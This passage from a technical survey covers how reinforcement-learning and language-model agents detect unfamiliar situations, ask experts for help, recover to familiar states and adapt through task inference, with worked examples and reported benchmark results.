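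An agent that asked the expert for help at random did better than agents using any of the action-based triggers, and about as well as one using Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests brought in the expert earlier, before the agent could make a mistake. A proposed trigger should therefore have to beat random requests made at the same rate, because beating an agent that never asks is too easy.

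The researchers trained two triggers on the test levels, which developers usually can't do, to see how much better a trigger could be. Both far outperformed every other trigger, and even the expert playing alone. The one that received the game image triggered requests for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received the agent's internal representation triggered them on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. Its requests came mostly near ledges, where the agent might otherwise jump over a coin.

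Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation probably doesn't include the coin, because training never required the agent to look for it. The second trigger still worked very well. It learned where help was useful without detecting what was new, but it needed experience of the test levels to do this.

### Learning when to hand over control

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the problem with YRC-Bench, a benchmark of 19 environments that include gridworlds, video games and simulated robot arms. At every step, an agent called the novice either acts or hands control to an expert, so it has to decide both when to ask for help and when to take control back. The novice has mastered its training tasks, but it interacts with the expert only during testing, on unfamiliar tasks.

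Each step of expert control reduces the return by a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, or 0.2 per step, and α is 0.5, then 20 steps of help reduce the return by 2 points. The researchers plot the average return against α and call the area under the curve AUC. This AUC measures return after the deduction for help and is unrelated to a detector's AUC.

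Before the novice has worked with the expert, developers have to choose how readily it will ask for help. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the situation on the training tasks. The finished novice stands in for the expert, and a weaker version, trained on fewer tasks, stands in for the novice. They then choose the trigger settings that work best for this pair. Methods that used this simulation came first in 14 of the 19 environments. However, the researchers left out environments in which they couldn't construct a suitably weak novice, so the simulation may work less well elsewhere.

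None of the 23 methods compared came first in more than 3 environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Triggers based on the novice's action scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, whereas Deep SVDD had done slightly better in Trinh and colleagues' single game. The count of first places probably exaggerates the lack of a clear winner, because many of the methods are close variants and may have split the wins. Even so, a developer couldn't safely choose a trigger from these results without testing it on the task at hand.

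The benchmark's experts are also always available, and each step of their help carries the same penalty. A human operator may be busy or need several seconds to understand the situation.

How uncertain an agent should be before it asks for advice also depends on how good the advice is. In *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026), a trained agent could consult a language model while crossing a grid of ice with holes in it. The agent asked when its uncertainty exceeded a threshold, which the researchers tuned separately for each model. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters needed thresholds above 0.9 to suppress bad advice. The largest model, with 72 billion, worked with a threshold as low as 0.12 on one map size, so the agent consulted it at nearly every step and still earned an average reward of 0.89 out of 1. None of the models could reliably cross the grid alone.

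### What a guarantee would require

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an agent can sometimes avoid irreparable mistakes while asking a mentor for help less and less often. The payoff μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the overall chance of getting through all T steps safely. For example, a 99.9% chance at each of 1,000 steps gives an overall chance of only 37%. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's.

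Their algorithm works as follows.

1. The agent keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that agree with the mentor's past answers. It usually picks one at random according to these weights.
2. At randomly chosen steps, the agent asks the mentor anyway, which lets it update the weights.
3. The agent also asks if the current situation is too far from every recorded situation in which the mentor chose the proposed action. Otherwise it takes that action.

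So the robot would brake late without asking only if the mentor had braked late in a similar situation. As T grows, the agent's regret and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. The most important is local generalisation, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. For situations x and x′ and a mentor policy πᵐ, it requires

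|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for some constant L. If the robot is half a metre from a place where it saw the mentor brake, copying that action can reduce its chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.5L. The assumption fails where a tiny difference matters a great deal, as at the edge of a loading dock.

The mentor must also follow a fixed policy that depends only on the agent's inputs. The theorem doesn't cover a human who can see ice that the robot's sensors can't, because that human may brake early on one occasion and late on another although the robot's inputs are identical. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn by standard methods. For some classes, the situations must also be reasonably spread out instead of chosen by an adversary. Finally, the mentor must answer before the agent acts.

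Without the restriction to a learnable class, however, Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent whose share of requests for help approaches zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the situations into many small regions, where knowing the safe action in one doesn't help the agent find it in another. The agent can't ask in every region, so it has to guess in some, and the small risks from those guesses add up.

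Even where the guarantee holds, it may take effect very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the share of steps where the agent asks for help shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n + 2)). Halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps when n = 1 and about 4 trillion times as many when n = 10. Regret is also measured against the mentor's performance, so an agent with a reckless mentor could have almost no regret and still crash.

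An agent can avoid catastrophe and still fail at its task. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward when some actions are irreversible. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help again approaches zero. The result shows what is possible in principle, but neither this proof nor the earlier one shows that a practical detector can recognise unfamiliar situations well enough.

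### Learning the way back

Sometimes no expert is available and stopping doesn't help. For example, a walking robot that has fallen onto its back has already stopped, but it still can't do its job. *SeRO* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) trains such an agent to return to familiar states. The agent's reward increases as its own uncertainty falls, so it needs no special reward for standing up or turning over.

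To measure uncertainty, SeRO runs the original policy's encoder, the part that processes the state, several times with dropout. It divides the variance of each output by the highest variance recorded for that output, giving a ratio uᵢ. It then combines these ratios into an "uncertainty distance":

d = Σᵢ uᵢ² / Σᵢ uᵢ

The distance d is an average of the outputs' ratios that gives more weight to the larger ones. If three outputs have ratios of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.37 but d is 0.75, so one very uncertain output still raises the distance. In unfamiliar states, the agent's reward is −d for the next state, multiplied by a constant. Once the agent is back in familiar states, it receives the task reward again.

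While learning to turn over, the agent might forget how to walk. SeRO therefore adds a penalty to the policy's training loss:

(1 − d) × KL(current policy ‖ original policy)

In familiar states, d is close to 0 and the penalty keeps the agent close to its original behaviour. In very unfamiliar ones, d is close to 1 and the agent is free to try something new.

Kim and colleagues tested SeRO on four simulated robots, starting them in positions they had never encountered in training. These are the original policies' average returns before retraining.

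| Robot | Familiar start | Unfamiliar start | Unfamiliar position |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 11,896 | −635 | upside down |
| Hopper | 3,411 | 758 | lying face up |
| Walker2D | 4,070 | 576 | lying face down |
| Ant | 5,555 | 1 | upside down |

With SeRO, all four robots learned to get up and recovered roughly their original performance. Agents that kept receiving the task reward in unfamiliar states failed on all four. The Ant, for example, learned to move on its back. Agents that received zero reward until they reached a familiar state learned more slowly, and on HalfCheetah they never reached one. In these tests the researchers told the agent which states were familiar, but SeRO did about as well when it used a threshold on d instead.

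Dropout worked here even though it had been unreliable in the tests of UBOOD. An upside-down robot is very different from an upright one, so this result doesn't show that SeRO could recognise subtler changes. Returning to familiar states is also the wrong aim when the change stays with the robot wherever it goes, as a heavy load does. A robot with a smudged camera might lower its uncertainty by facing a blank wall.

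SeRO's main limitation as a fallback is that it learns after deployment. The simulated robots could thrash about for as long as necessary, but a real one might damage itself or hit someone. If the alarm comes two seconds before a collision, the robot has no time to learn a recovery.

Developers can instead train a recovery policy in advance. *Back to the Manifold* (2022) adds a recovery step to a robot policy that imitates human demonstrations. After the researchers pushed the robot to a random position, it always returned to familiar states and usually completed its task. *SEVI* (2026) switches to a recovery policy when epistemic uncertainty is high. That policy learned from recoveries performed by human operators, including 200 for a real robot plugging in a USB connector. Those demonstrations began close to known kinds of failure, so the policy may not help with a failure nobody expected.

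A recovery policy can fail even when the alarm comes in time. In *Recovery RL* (2020), a recovery policy takes over when the estimated risk is high. In most tasks, this policy was already in control when the agent broke a safety constraint. The paper suggests calling a human instead if a good recovery policy is too hard to learn.

*SafeExplorer* (2026) identifies a related problem with testing. It tested its recovery policies from randomly generated starting positions, none of which had the agent lying face down, although an agent can end up that way in operation. Developers can avoid this gap by saving the states in which alarms occur and testing the fallback from those states.

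## Adapting with fixed weights by inferring the new task

Slowing down or calling an operator may keep the warehouse robot safe on ice, but it doesn't make the robot better at braking there. Further training might, but it takes time and data. Some agents can adapt sooner because their policy takes recent experience as an input. A policy without memory, π(a | s), gives the same action probabilities whenever it receives the same state. A policy of the form π(a | s, h) also receives a history h of recent states, actions and sometimes rewards. Suppose the robot approaches a corner at its usual speed. With the same network weights, it brakes 1 metre before the corner if h contains ten normal stops, but 4 metres before if h contains two slides.

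To behave like this, the robot has to work out which task or environment it is in. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines task inference as inferring a distribution over tasks from the agent's experience so far. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent practises on many tasks, usually without knowing which one it currently faces, so it learns how to adapt as well as how to act.

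### Why limited training leaves an agent uncertain

An agent may need task inference even if its sensors show it everything. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in each zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. The robot trains in a few zoos and learns to read their maps perfectly, so ordinary training favours the map. But if it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows works better in a new zoo.

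The map shows where the otters are, but several ways of reading it fit all the training zoos equally well. Ghosh and colleagues treat each possibility as a separate environment M. Given the training data D, the agent's expected return in deployment is an average over these environments:

J(π) = Σ P(M | D) J_M(π)

They call this problem an epistemic POMDP, or partially observable MDP, because the agent can't observe which M it is in.

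In one test, an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture. It lost a point for each wrong guess and kept guessing until it was right. The standard agent learned to give a fixed answer to each picture, so if its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess indefinitely. Suppose a picture shows trousers with probability 0.8 and a dress with probability 0.2. An agent that remembers its guesses can try trousers first and then a dress, making 0.2 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, choosing each item in proportion to the square root of its probability. It then guesses trousers two thirds of the time and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average.

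The best policy may even take an action that would be a mistake in every environment the agent considers possible. For example, the robot might consider an aisle equally likely to be dry or icy.

| Plan | Return if dry | Return if icy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 10 | −90 | −40 |
| Drive slowly | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Test the brakes, then choose a speed | 9 | 3 | 6 |

Testing the brakes wastes a point in both cases, but it is the best plan on average. When an agent is already nearly certain, though, it can do better by skipping the test. If the robot is 99.5% sure that the aisle is dry, driving fast earns 9.5 on average and testing first earns about 9.0. Ghosh and colleagues also note that when only one episode counts, the best policy explores less than one designed to learn everything about its environment.

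LEEP, a practical method, trains four policies on different samples of the training levels, penalises them for disagreeing, and combines them. In tests on four video games with 200 training levels each, it clearly outperformed a standard agent on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, the standard agent's return on new levels fell during training to below that of its random starting policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. These results support accounting for uncertainty during training, but they don't show the value of gathering information, because LEEP's policy has no memory.

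### Memory as a learning algorithm

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on a stream of randomly generated tasks. At each step, the network receives the state, its last action, the reward and a signal that marks the end of an episode, and updates its memory. The agent spends several episodes on each task, and its memory carries over between episodes but resets when the task changes. Training maximises the total reward over all of a task's episodes, so the agent can benefit from using the first episode to find out how the task works. During deployment, the network's weights stay fixed and only its memory changes.

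Duan and colleagues tested RL² on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player chooses among slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. With 5 machines and 10 plays, RL² won 6.7 times on average, compared with 5.0 for random play and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a strategy that mathematicians designed for this problem. With 50 machines and 500 plays, RL² won 438.9 times and the Gittins index 463.7. When the researchers trained the same type of network to imitate the Gittins index, it performed as well as the index. The network therefore had enough memory, but reinforcement learning hadn't trained it to use that memory as well as possible.

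In both cases the test problems were new but came from the same random generator as the training problems. The results show that a network can learn to learn within a family of tasks, but not whether this ability extends to tasks outside it.

RL² also needs to receive the reward during deployment. The reward lets it adapt to a goal change, which a dynamics detector can't detect. The warehouse robot could try the new counter after it stops receiving reward at the old one, but only if something in the warehouse signals that the delivery failed.

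### Keeping an explicit belief about the task

PEARL, from *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019), represents the task with a short list of numbers, z. Training produces an encoder, which infers a distribution over z from recorded transitions, and a policy π(a | s, z). The distribution shows what the agent believes about its task, which a recurrent memory doesn't. In a new task, according to *Improved Robustness and Safety for Pre-Adaptation of Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021), PEARL draws z at random from a standard normal distribution and keeps it for a whole episode. It then infers a better distribution from the experience it has gathered.

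PEARL's policy receives a single guess about the task, with no measure of its uncertainty. The robot might guess that the floor is dry and drive at full speed for an entire episode, even if the floor is just as likely to be icy.

VariBAD (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) gives the policy the whole belief instead. A recurrent encoder updates the mean and standard deviation of the task variables at every step, and the policy receives both. A second network, the decoder, helps train the encoder by predicting past and future states and rewards from those variables. The agent doesn't use the decoder during deployment. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VariBAD as a combination of RL² and PEARL.

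Zintgraf and colleagues compared these strategies in a small grid with a hidden goal. An agent that repeatedly guesses a goal position and goes straight there, as PEARL would, often revisits cells it has already ruled out. It took six episodes to match an agent that knew where the goal was. The best possible search strategy, which checks the remaining cells in an efficient order, matched that agent from the second episode, and VariBAD matched it from the third. The test goals again came from the training distribution.

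In a more recent method, described in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference* (2026), the agent infers its task from existing recordings of that task. The agent doesn't have to explore, but the warehouse would first have to record another robot, or a human driver, on the ice.

### Estimating hidden physical properties

A walking robot has to work out what it is walking on before it falls. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) designed Rapid Motor Adaptation, which lets a four-legged robot adapt within a fraction of a second. They trained it entirely in simulation, in two stages.

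1. The simulator supplies 17 numbers that describe the environment, such as friction, payload, motor strength and the height of the ground. An encoder compresses them into 8 numbers, z, and the policy learns to walk using the robot's state, its previous action and z.
2. A real robot doesn't have access to the 17 numbers, so a second network learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. Its training loss is the squared difference between its estimate and the true z.

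The estimate is possible because a leg responds differently to the same command on different ground. If the robot commands a joint to move 10 degrees and it moves only 7, the foot may be stuck or the load may be heavy. In the second stage, the robot walks using its own imperfect estimates, because a network that learned only from smooth walking might fail when the robot stumbled.

During deployment, the network updates z ten times a second while the policy chooses 100 actions a second. When the robot stepped onto an oily plastic sheet, two of the eight numbers in z changed as it slipped and stayed changed while the surface was slippery. The robot recovered its normal gait and crossed the oil in 90% of attempts.

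In simulation, the researchers tested RMA on slightly wider ranges than in training. For example, payloads reached 7 kilograms instead of 6, and friction reached 6.0 instead of 4.5.

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| True z from the simulator | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| One cautious policy for all conditions, without z | 62.4% |
| Estimates of the 17 physical numbers | 56.5% |
| RMA without adaptation | 52.1% |

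Estimating the actual physical values worked much worse than estimating z. Kumar and colleagues explain that z doesn't need to be physically correct as long as it leads to the right action. Different causes can have the same effect on a leg, so the robot may not need to tell them apart.

This may be why RMA also worked on ground that the simulator couldn't produce. The real robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without a failure, and walked down the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of attempts. It carried loads of up to 12 kilograms, twice the maximum in training and as much as its own weight. Without adaptation, it stopped moving forward under loads above 8 kilograms, though it rarely fell. The indoor tests used only about five attempts per condition, so the exact success rates are uncertain.

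RMA receives no reward, so it could adapt to ice but not to a new delivery counter. It also retains nothing for longer than half a second, so the warehouse robot would have to start slipping again before it could adapt each time it returned to the cold store.

### In-context reinforcement learning

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can refer back to a much longer history, called the context. In in-context reinforcement learning, an agent's performance on a new task improves as its context grows, while its weights stay fixed. RL² already fits this description. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a common hypothesis that the agent's network implicitly runs a learning algorithm each time it processes its context.

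Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate a reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran the algorithm on many separate tasks and recorded its entire learning history, from unskilled early episodes to skilled late ones. The transformer then learned to predict each action from the history before it, which required modelling how the algorithm improves. A transformer trained only on expert behaviour mostly failed to learn new tasks, because its training data contained no improvement to imitate. In a dark room with a hidden goal, the transformer needed a context covering two to four episodes to learn near-optimally.

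Algorithm Distillation was also tested outside its training distribution, on a row of ten slot machines. The odd-numbered machines were more likely to pay out in 95% of training problems, while the even-numbered ones were more likely to pay out in 95% of test problems. Algorithm Distillation still learned which machines paid out, almost as well as the algorithm it had imitated. RL² learned well on the training problems but failed on the test problems.

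A likely reason is that RL² earned more reward in training by assuming that odd-numbered machines pay. Algorithm Distillation imitated a method that starts with no preference between machines, so its training favored this shortcut less. Knowledge that speeds up adaptation within the training family can prevent adaptation outside it. However, the reversed problems weren't entirely new, since even-numbered machines had also paid out in 5% of training problems.

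*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) applied RL²'s approach on a much larger scale. It trained DeepMind's agent AdA, a transformer, with reinforcement learning in a simulated 3D world, with tasks from a pool of 25 billion. Each task has its own rules about what happens when objects touch, and some of these rules are hidden from the agent. For example, a black cube might vanish when it touches a yellow sphere, leaving a purple cube behind. AdA gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and its memory carries over between them.

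AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the training distribution. It had trained with at most six attempts per task but kept improving when given up to 13. The researchers also compared AdA with human players on 30 tasks written by hand. Both improved over a similar number of attempts, although the humans reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

According to the 2025 paper on safe in-context learning, researchers have overlooked the safety of such adaptation. AdA can start afresh on its next attempt after a mistake, but an agent that breaks a parcel in the warehouse can't undo the damage.

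### Confidently choosing the wrong task

All these methods learn during training to recognise tasks, and they may treat a new task as one they already know. Suppose the robot has trained on floors with friction values of 0.2 and 0.8, and considers both equally likely. Its friction measurements have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. It now measures 1.5, perhaps because someone has laid a rubber mat.

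The evidence for 0.8 over 0.2 is the ratio of the two likelihoods:

exp(−(1.5 − 0.8)² / (2 × 0.3²)) / exp(−(1.5 − 0.2)² / (2 × 0.3²)) = exp(6.67) ≈ 790

The robot is now 99.9% sure that the friction is 0.8. But the measurement of 1.5 is (1.5 − 0.8)/0.3 = 2.3 standard deviations from 0.8, and a floor with friction 0.8 would produce a measurement at least that far away only about 2% of the time. If the robot brakes as it would on an ordinary dry floor, it may stop much more sharply than planned and throw off its parcels.

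Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, only compares the available explanations, so it doesn't reveal this problem. It divides the likelihood of each explanation by the total, so a poor one still gets almost all the probability if the alternative is much worse. Further measurements make the robot more confident. If five measurements average 1.5, the ratio becomes about 300 trillion to 1. But their average is 5.2 standard errors from 0.8, which would almost never happen if 0.8 were correct.

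The agent therefore needs a separate misfit test to check whether even the best-fitting known task explains the observations. In this example, the test could measure how many standard errors separate the average measurement from the nearest known friction value. This distance is another anomaly score, so developers can accumulate it over several steps and calibrate its threshold as they would for other detectors.

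Another solution is to include "something else" among the possible explanations. Suppose the robot starts with a 1% belief that the floor is unfamiliar, with friction anywhere between 0 and 2. A measurement of 1.5 raises this belief to about 10%, and five measurements that average 1.5 raise it above 99.9%. The robot can then tell that neither familiar floor fits, but it still has no policy for the new one.

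Learned encoders probably have the same weakness. VariBAD's encoder might learn in training that ten steps are enough to identify any task, and then output low uncertainty after ten steps of an unfamiliar task. Developers could test for misfit by keeping VariBAD's decoder running after training and comparing its predictions with the actual states and rewards, much as PEDM does with states. Zintgraf and colleagues didn't test this.

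Like other detectors, a misfit test may raise an alarm even when the agent is coping well. RMA, for example, coped well on sand and grass, although its simulator never included them. Choosing the wrong task does harm only if the right task requires different actions.

### New parameters, new combinations and new rules

How far an agent can adapt depends on what is new about the task. If a robot has trained with loads of up to 20 kilograms, a 25-kilogram load is a new parameter value. Carrying a heavy load on ice is a new combination if the robot has encountered ice and heavy loads only separately. A floor that starts moving when the robot brakes follows a new rule.

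In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2025) tested new parameter values in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their mass, size, engine type and other properties were. The agents trained on the most ordinary 80% and then drove the rest. Their method, SPARC, resembles RMA but trains both stages at once. The oracle in the table receives the car's true properties but no history.

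| Policy | Inputs besides the current observation | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | none | 95.2% | 81.9% | 100% |
| History only | history | 92.6% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
| RMA | history | 97.1% | 78.0% | 100% |
| SPARC | history | 98.1% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Oracle | true car properties | 90.9% | 89.6% | 85.3% |

The figures show the share of unfamiliar cars with which each policy completed a lap, averaged over three training runs. SPARC did best overall among the policies usable without knowing the car's properties. But the policy with no memory did nearly as well on two of the three tracks. Most of the success on those two tracks came from generalisation, because this policy can't adapt to its experience.

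With ordinary cars, the oracle completed laps 99% to 100% of the time. With unusual cars, it did worse on two tracks than the policy that knew nothing about the car. The lack of a history can't explain this, because neither policy had one. The oracle probably learned responses to the properties of ordinary cars that didn't work for unusual ones. An agent can therefore infer its task perfectly and still perform badly if the task differs from those it trained on.

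Grooten and colleagues also varied the strength of simulated wind for three walking robots, and tested them on ranges twice as wide as in training. In winds outside the training range, HalfCheetah had an average return of 10,018 with SPARC, 9,034 with RMA and 5,725 with no memory. On another robot, Walker2D, a policy that received a history but no information about the wind during training scored 1,535, while the policy without memory scored 2,496. Adding a history can greatly improve returns or reduce them, so developers need to test an adaptive policy against one without memory.

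The evidence on new combinations is more encouraging. Laskin and colleagues placed an invisible key and an invisible door in a dark room with 81 cells, which gives 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer was trained on data from fewer than 2,000 of them but learned to perform almost optimally on a test set of mostly unseen ones. AdA's new tasks also combine familiar kinds of objects and rules in new ways. In both cases, however, the agent had encountered the individual parts many times.

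AdA did worse when a task needed an unfamiliar kind of solution. In one of the hand-written tasks, the player has to use one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in AdA's training world. Human players could solve it, but AdA couldn't. This is only one task. Since AdA's training did include some tool use, a completely new rule could be harder still.

Another test came from an update to Gran Turismo that changed the game's physics in ways no agent had encountered. The share of unusual cars with which the agent failed to complete a lap was below 5% for SPARC and about 10% for the oracle. The oracle's inputs described the car but not the new physics, while SPARC could observe the effects of both in its recent history. This result suggests that inferring the task from experience works better than relying on a fixed list of properties, at least when the changes are modest enough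 for the agent's existing driving skills to work.

### Training on a wider range of tasks

The most direct remedy is to include more kinds of task in training. When DeepMind's researchers increased the task pool from 200 million to 25 billion, AdA scored higher on new tasks. The improvement was largest on the tasks that were hardest for it, and the larger of two networks gained more. The choice of tasks also mattered, as agents trained on randomly chosen tasks adapted much less well than agents trained mainly on tasks they could still improve at. All of these test tasks came from the training distribution, so the improvement within that distribution doesn't show that AdA could adapt to a different world.

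Training on a wider range of tasks can also make a policy too cautious if it can't identify the current one. In the RMA tests, the single policy for all conditions succeeded less often than the adaptive one, even though both trained on the same range. Broad training therefore works best with task inference.

Developers who can't collect more tasks could generate imagined ones from a learned model. If m₁ and m₂ are the model's descriptions of floors with friction values of 0.2 and 0.8, a mixture describes a new floor:

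m = (1 − w) m₁ + w m₂

If the descriptions vary in proportion to friction, w = 0.5 gives a friction of 0.5, and the robot can practise on that floor without anyone building it. Imagining a friction of 1.5 would require a w of about 2.2, which takes the model far beyond its data, so the floor it describes may not behave like any real one. No value of w produces a floor that moves. Imagined tasks are therefore better for filling gaps between known tasks than for extending their range.

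*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives bounds on how well meta-learned agents generalise when test tasks follow a different distribution from the training tasks. Such bounds typically depend on how much the two distributions differ, which developers can't measure for a change nobody has anticipated. If the agent has no suitable action for any task it can infer, it has to update its weights, because adding more experience to its memory won't help.

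## Agents built on large pretrained models in unfamiliar tasks

A large language model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, from an enormous collection of text. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it a written task, then repeatedly asking it for an action and showing it the result. When such an agent adapts, its weights usually stay fixed while its context grows, as with in-context reinforcement learning. It is much harder to tell what is unfamiliar to this kind of agent than to the warehouse robot, whose developers can list every floor it trained on. The developers of a booking agent often can't find out whether the model's training text included a particular website, or a hundred similar ones.

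### Why "unseen" is hard to check

Sometimes a model's behaviour reveals what it was trained on. The puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmarks are coloured grids, which a model receives as grids of numbers. In one test, the prompt didn't mention the benchmark or explain which number stood for which colour, but Google's Gemini 3 still used the right colours in its reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that ARC-AGI data must be well represented in the model. The test doesn't show whether the model had seen the private test puzzles.

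A new puzzle can also be familiar to a model that has trained on similar ones. The Foundation describes how a developer could have a model generate such puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check. After millions of rounds, a private puzzle may be so close to the generated ones that the model hardly needs to adapt.

Release dates give limited evidence of whether a task is new to a model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model is unlikely to have trained on that game, but it may have learned a lot about the first Slay the Spire.

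An unfamiliar task may also use familiar words. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, describe an agent that has to book a flight on a website it has never used. It clicks a button labelled "Go" and expects a list of flights, but the site opens a window that asks it to confirm the date. Nothing in the wording warned of this. A detector might measure how surprising the page's n tokens (words or parts of words) are to the model:

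surprise = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

If the model gives each token in an ordinary sentence a probability of 0.5, the average surprise is 0.69. For an odd label such as "dest_field", with a probability of 0.01 per token, it is 4.6. The detector would therefore flag a strange label on a box that works normally, but not an ordinary button that does something unexpected.

### What the agent's outputs can reveal

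Developers can also compute the entropy of the agent's next output, as PEOC does for a policy's actions. With language outputs, this can overstate the agent's uncertainty about what to do, because the same action can be worded in many ways. An agent that outputs "click Go" half the time and "press the Go button" the other half has an entropy of 0.69, even though it always does the same thing.

A better measure is disagreement between samples. The developers ask the model for the next action several times and group the answers by the action they propose. If four of five answers are to click "Go" and one is to choose a date first, 4 of the 10 pairs disagree. But if all five are to click "Go", disagreement is zero, even though the date window is about to open. The agent can't react until the change reaches its inputs, as with UBOOD on invisible ice.

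A failed prediction would reveal the change one step later. The agent writes down what it expects before it clicks, then compares this with the new page, much as PEDM compares predicted and actual states. It is hard to decide how precise the prediction should be. "The page will change" never fails, so it can't detect anything, while a prediction of the exact page fails whenever a price or an advertisement changes. A useful prediction, such as "a list of flights will appear", leaves out details that don't affect the task, and the agent has to judge which details those are.

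### Failure detectors for robot policies

The largest robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction as input and output movements. They may receive instructions that never occurred in their training, so a failure detector that works on only one task is of limited use. *SAFE* (2025) introduces a detector that takes the policy's internal features (the numbers its network computes on the way to an action) and outputs a single score for the likelihood of failure. The researchers found that these features carry information about success and failure that is similar across tasks. They trained the detector on successful and failed runs and tested it on unseen tasks. It detected failures better than the methods they compared it with, and had the best trade-off between accuracy and speed.

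SAFE's results suggest that some signs of failure transfer to new tasks, but SAFE is not a novelty detector. If the policy handles an unfamiliar task well, SAFE should give it a low score. That suits a detector used to decide when to intervene, but the score wouldn't tell an operator that the task was new. SAFE also sets its threshold by conformal prediction, and a threshold calibrated on familiar tasks may not keep the same false alarm rate on new ones. For example, if 5% of successful runs exceed the threshold on familiar tasks, the share could be much higher on a new task where the policy moves more hesitantly but still succeeds.

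SAFE also needs recorded failures, while FAIL-Detect, from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), learns a score without them. It then uses conformal prediction to set a band of normal scores over the course of a run. In simulation, its average best balanced accuracy across several candidate scores was about 76%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the detector catches and the share of successful runs it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 50%.

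If a detector correctly classified 76% of failed runs and 76% of successful runs, and one run in ten failed, only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. FAIL-Detect's best detection times were on average shorter than a successful run, but this doesn't show whether the robot could still have prevented the failure. The 76% also doesn't show that the detector transfers to new tasks. A score that measures how far a run departs from known successful runs might be high for any unfamiliar task, whether the robot is failing or not.

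### Exploring before the first task

Chen and colleagues' study, originally titled *Grounded Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents*, tests two ways for an agent to adapt to a new website or set of software functions. In the first, dynamics grounding, the agent explores before it receives any tasks from users.

1. A language model invents ten personas or goals for the environment, such as a first-time user who searches for a flight without choosing a date.
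2. For each one, an agent tries out the environment, for up to 30 steps on a website. After every action, a model summarises what happened as a rule, such as "clicking Go on the main page opens a calendar".
3. The agent receives the growing list of rules while it explores, which encourages it to try something new.
4. Another model removes trivial and repetitive rules. The rest go into the agent's context for all later tasks.

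On BFCLv3, a benchmark in which agents call software functions, the rules raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 55.5% to 64.0%. Without the filtering in step 4, the rate was 61.0%. On WebArena, which has 812 tasks on copies of five types of website, the success rate of the smaller GPT-4o mini rose from 12% to 18%. An earlier method that trained a separate model to predict the next page reached 13.5%. GPT-4o mini did as well with rules from its own exploration (19%) as with rules that GPT-4.1 had found.

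For GPT-4.1 on WebArena, the results varied greatly between sites.

| Part of WebArena | Tasks | GPT-4.1 alone | GPT-4.1 with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 187 | 37% | 33% |
| Shop administration | 182 | 31% | 27% |
| GitLab | 180 | 48% | 45% |
| Map | 109 | 28% | 31% |
| Reddit | 106 | 29% | 42% |
| Several sites at once | 48 | 2% | 23% |

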